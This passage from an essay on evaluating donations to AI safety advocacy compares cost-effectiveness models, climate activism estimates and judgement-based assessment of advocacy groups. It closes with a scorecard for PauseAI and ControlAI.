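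Grants depend on personal judgement, such as the rules of thumb that thezvi uses when he advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He tells donors to favour work they know about at first hand. He argues that the opportunities that look good to everyone probably have funding already, and that the remaining ones that are easy to judge are those other donors passed over. He also leaves organisations he considers a poor use of money off his public list without saying so. A group may therefore be missing because he disliked it or because he never looked at it.

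His advice suits someone who has volunteered with a local chapter for a year and knows whether its meetings produce results. It is less useful to a stranger, and it favours groups whose members know people with money.

### Counting research years and tons of carbon

Some evaluators have tried to quantify the benefits of similar work. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes a model, built for the Center for AI Safety, that measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them). The model adjusts for who does the work, counting a professor as ten scientists, for instance, and an engineer as a tenth of one.

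The simplest example is a programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would work for 58 years, from two years after the programme until retirement. Without the programme, they would work on topics of no use to safety. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, so the programme adds 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million.

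The full model also accounts for people leaving the field and discounts research by 20% for each year it is delayed. That discount alone would cut the 11.6 years to about 0.6. After all adjustments, the model estimates 140 research years per $1 million for student groups at top universities, 340 for undergraduate research stipends, 19 for a summer course and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, an expensive programme for high school students. The choice of discount rate greatly changes these totals but has little effect on the ranking, except that student groups come first if the rate is very high and joint last if it is very low.

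The model's builders call its assumptions first guesses and warn against treating its results as a verdict. Even with perfect inputs, it would not suit public outreach, because it counts only research years. If a leaflet leads a teacher to write to her representative, and the letter changes the outcome of a vote on a safety law, the leaflet still scores zero. A PauseAI stall would score only when a passer-by became a researcher, which isn't the stall's purpose. A total of research years also leaves out political backlash.

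Climate activism is a closer comparison, because climate activists also try to change laws. *Fighting Climate Change with Progressive Activism in the US* (Stein and Huynh, 2021), written for the climate charity evaluator Giving Green, estimated what activism costs per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. It used the revenue of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, as the cost. In its realistic case, activism raised the chance of passing an ambitious Democratic bill by five percentage points. The bill would avoid 3,200 million tons by 2030, so the expected effect was 160 million tons. A small effect on more modest bipartisan bills added about four million tons. The cost came to $0.15 per ton, which suggests total spending of about $24.5 million.

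The estimate depends mostly on the five points, a figure that Stein and Huynh chose after talking to experts and called highly subjective. If the true effect was half a point, the cost rises from $0.15 to $1.23 per ton. Another evaluator put the Clean Air Task Force, a respected lobbying organisation, at $0.29, so activism looked cheaper at the first figure but about four times as expensive at the second. In the worst case, activists made bipartisan bills less likely to pass and so increased emissions, though Stein and Huynh thought this very unlikely. The estimate also depends on a single provision to pay for clean electricity, which accounted for 92% of the ambitious bill's emissions savings. If Congress had passed the bill without it, the cost would have been about $1.46 per ton even with the five points.

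Giving Green's *Activism* (2021) now opens by warning that the model may be out of date. By the end of 2021, Giving Green had stopped recommending Sunrise's education fund, for reasons the model didn't cover. Sunrise's budget had grown from $50,000 in 2017 to $15 million in 2020, its members were in conflict, and it had no clear strategy for the following years. Critics had also objected that Sunrise might turn climate policy into a partisan fight.

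A model of an AI safety group's impact would rest on even less evidence. Climate evaluators can at least estimate how many tons of emissions a bill would prevent, but nobody can measure how much a pause in AI development would reduce the chance of extinction. Building such a model could still help a donor see which guess matters most, as the five points did for Sunrise.

### Judging the advocates instead

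Giving Green ended up judging the organisation rather than its results. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt had recommended this approach to funders in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). They compared two large American campaigns. One led to the health care reform of 2010. The other, for limits on carbon emissions, had money, business allies and an Oscar-winning film, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. They thought the difference might be mostly luck, in which case the result is weak evidence of which campaign was better run.

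They proposed asking whether an organisation can notice political change, adapt to it, keep talented people and earn the trust of others in its field. They advised funders to spread their money over many groups and judge those groups together over many years. They also warned against using milestones to measure progress, because a small victory can rouse opponents or convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem.

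Twelve years later, in Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to spinning a revolver with 20,000 chambers every day. Taken literally, the one loaded chamber would come up about once in 55 years, and a one-year assessment would have less than a 2% chance of catching it. Preparation matters, since a group with no bill ready will miss its opportunity, but most of the time there are no visible results to assess.

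Holley, Carr and King disagreed. Their foundation had paid for a report on how American schools evaluate teachers, and soon after its release the education secretary, Arne Duncan, cited it in a speech. They considered this clear and objective evidence of impact. The speech shows that Duncan used the report, but he may already have wanted the reform and cited the report to support it. Their measures for a later report included press coverage and downloads, and Teles gave downloads as an example of a vanity metric.

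Anyone can check whether a speech, a signature or a bill exists, and an advocate who refuses such checks deserves suspicion. Working out who caused these outcomes takes knowledge of the people involved. *Assessing Advocacy*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a compromise between measurement and judgement, in which funders score a campaign on nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions, and use the scores to support their judgement rather than replace it.

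The Center for AI Policy is a case that supports Teles and Schmitt's approach. Judged by its 400 meetings with congressional staff, the center would have looked excellent, but a close look at the organisation would have revealed the staffing problems that reportedly put funders off.

An assessment is less reliable when it relies on reputation. Teles and Schmitt praise MoveOn, an American online campaign group that met scepticism for years because it worked so differently from others. A donor who had asked established advocates about MoveOn in its early days would probably have decided not to give. PauseAI is in a similar position because many AI safety professionals distrust protest. These professionals also know each other well, so five who give a donor the same opinion may all have heard it from one person. A fairer survey would include people the group is trying to influence, such as legislative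 aides and local journalists.

The approach can also excuse failure indefinitely, because a group that achieves nothing can always say its moment has not come. To prevent this, a donor can test whether a group adapts as it claims. The group would name a tactic it is unsure about and the result that would make it drop that tactic, and a year later the donor would check what it did. Supporting several groups is also easier for a foundation than for a volunteer with one free evening a week, who has to choose one. The volunteer will learn more about a group by attending two meetings than by reading its strategy.

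### A scorecard for PauseAI and ControlAI

The scorecard below applies the seven steps to two groups, using public figures up to the end of November 2026, and adds a row on whether each group adapts. A blank means that a donor still has to ask, not that the answer is zero. Neither group has agreed to the tests suggested in the last row.

| Question | PauseAI | ControlAI (British campaign) |
|---|---|---|
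| What does it want? | A pause on frontier AI by treaty | Laws and a treaty against superintelligence |
| How does it expect to get it? | Public pressure makes it safer for politicians to act | Lawmakers whom it briefs speak out and win over others |
| What did it do? | Protests, letters, training; number of meetings with politicians: **blank** | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 (own count) |
| What came of it first? | 681 volunteer applications in one week of September 2026 (own count) | 125 lawmakers signed its statement by May 2026 |
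| Did that last or deepen? | Applicants still active months later: **blank** | More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a ban |
| Did policy change? | Google DeepMind shared a model early after a critical letter in 2025; cause unclear | An MP introduced its bill in September 2026; the government rejected a ban |
| How much was its doing? | **Blank** | **Blank**, except that emails alone may have won 5 to 10 signatures |
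| Money spent | Under $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026 (own figure) | **Blank** |
| Volunteer hours | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| Cost per additional result | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| Possible harm | Association with the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home; effect on public opinion: **blank** | Effect on lawmakers who declined to sign: **blank** |
| Does it adapt? | Replaced a leadership of about 20 with a small paid team in 2026 | Moved from amending a government bill to promoting its own |
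| What would lower the verdict? | Fewer than one in 20 of the autumn's applicants still active in spring 2027 | Lawmakers invited early speak out no more often than those invited later |

ControlAI has evidence for later steps in its chain of impact than PauseAI does. Outsiders can check the signatures and the bill, whereas most of PauseAI's numbers measure its own growth. This is partly because the two groups do different jobs. If PauseAI's letters made a politician more willing to sign ControlAI's statement, only ControlAI would get credit for the signature.

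Some of the missing figures would be easy to collect. PauseAI could count how many of its autumn applicants come to a meeting in March, and ask a sample of its chapters to log their hours for a month. ControlAI could state what its British campaign has cost. Each $1 million spent would work out to $8,000 for each of the 125 signatures, or about $27,000 per additional signature if only 30% of them were additional. Estimating that percentage will take longer, since it requires interviews with the signatories or a lottery among lawmakers whom ControlAI has not yet approached. A donor considering a large gift to either group could offer to pay for that work first.
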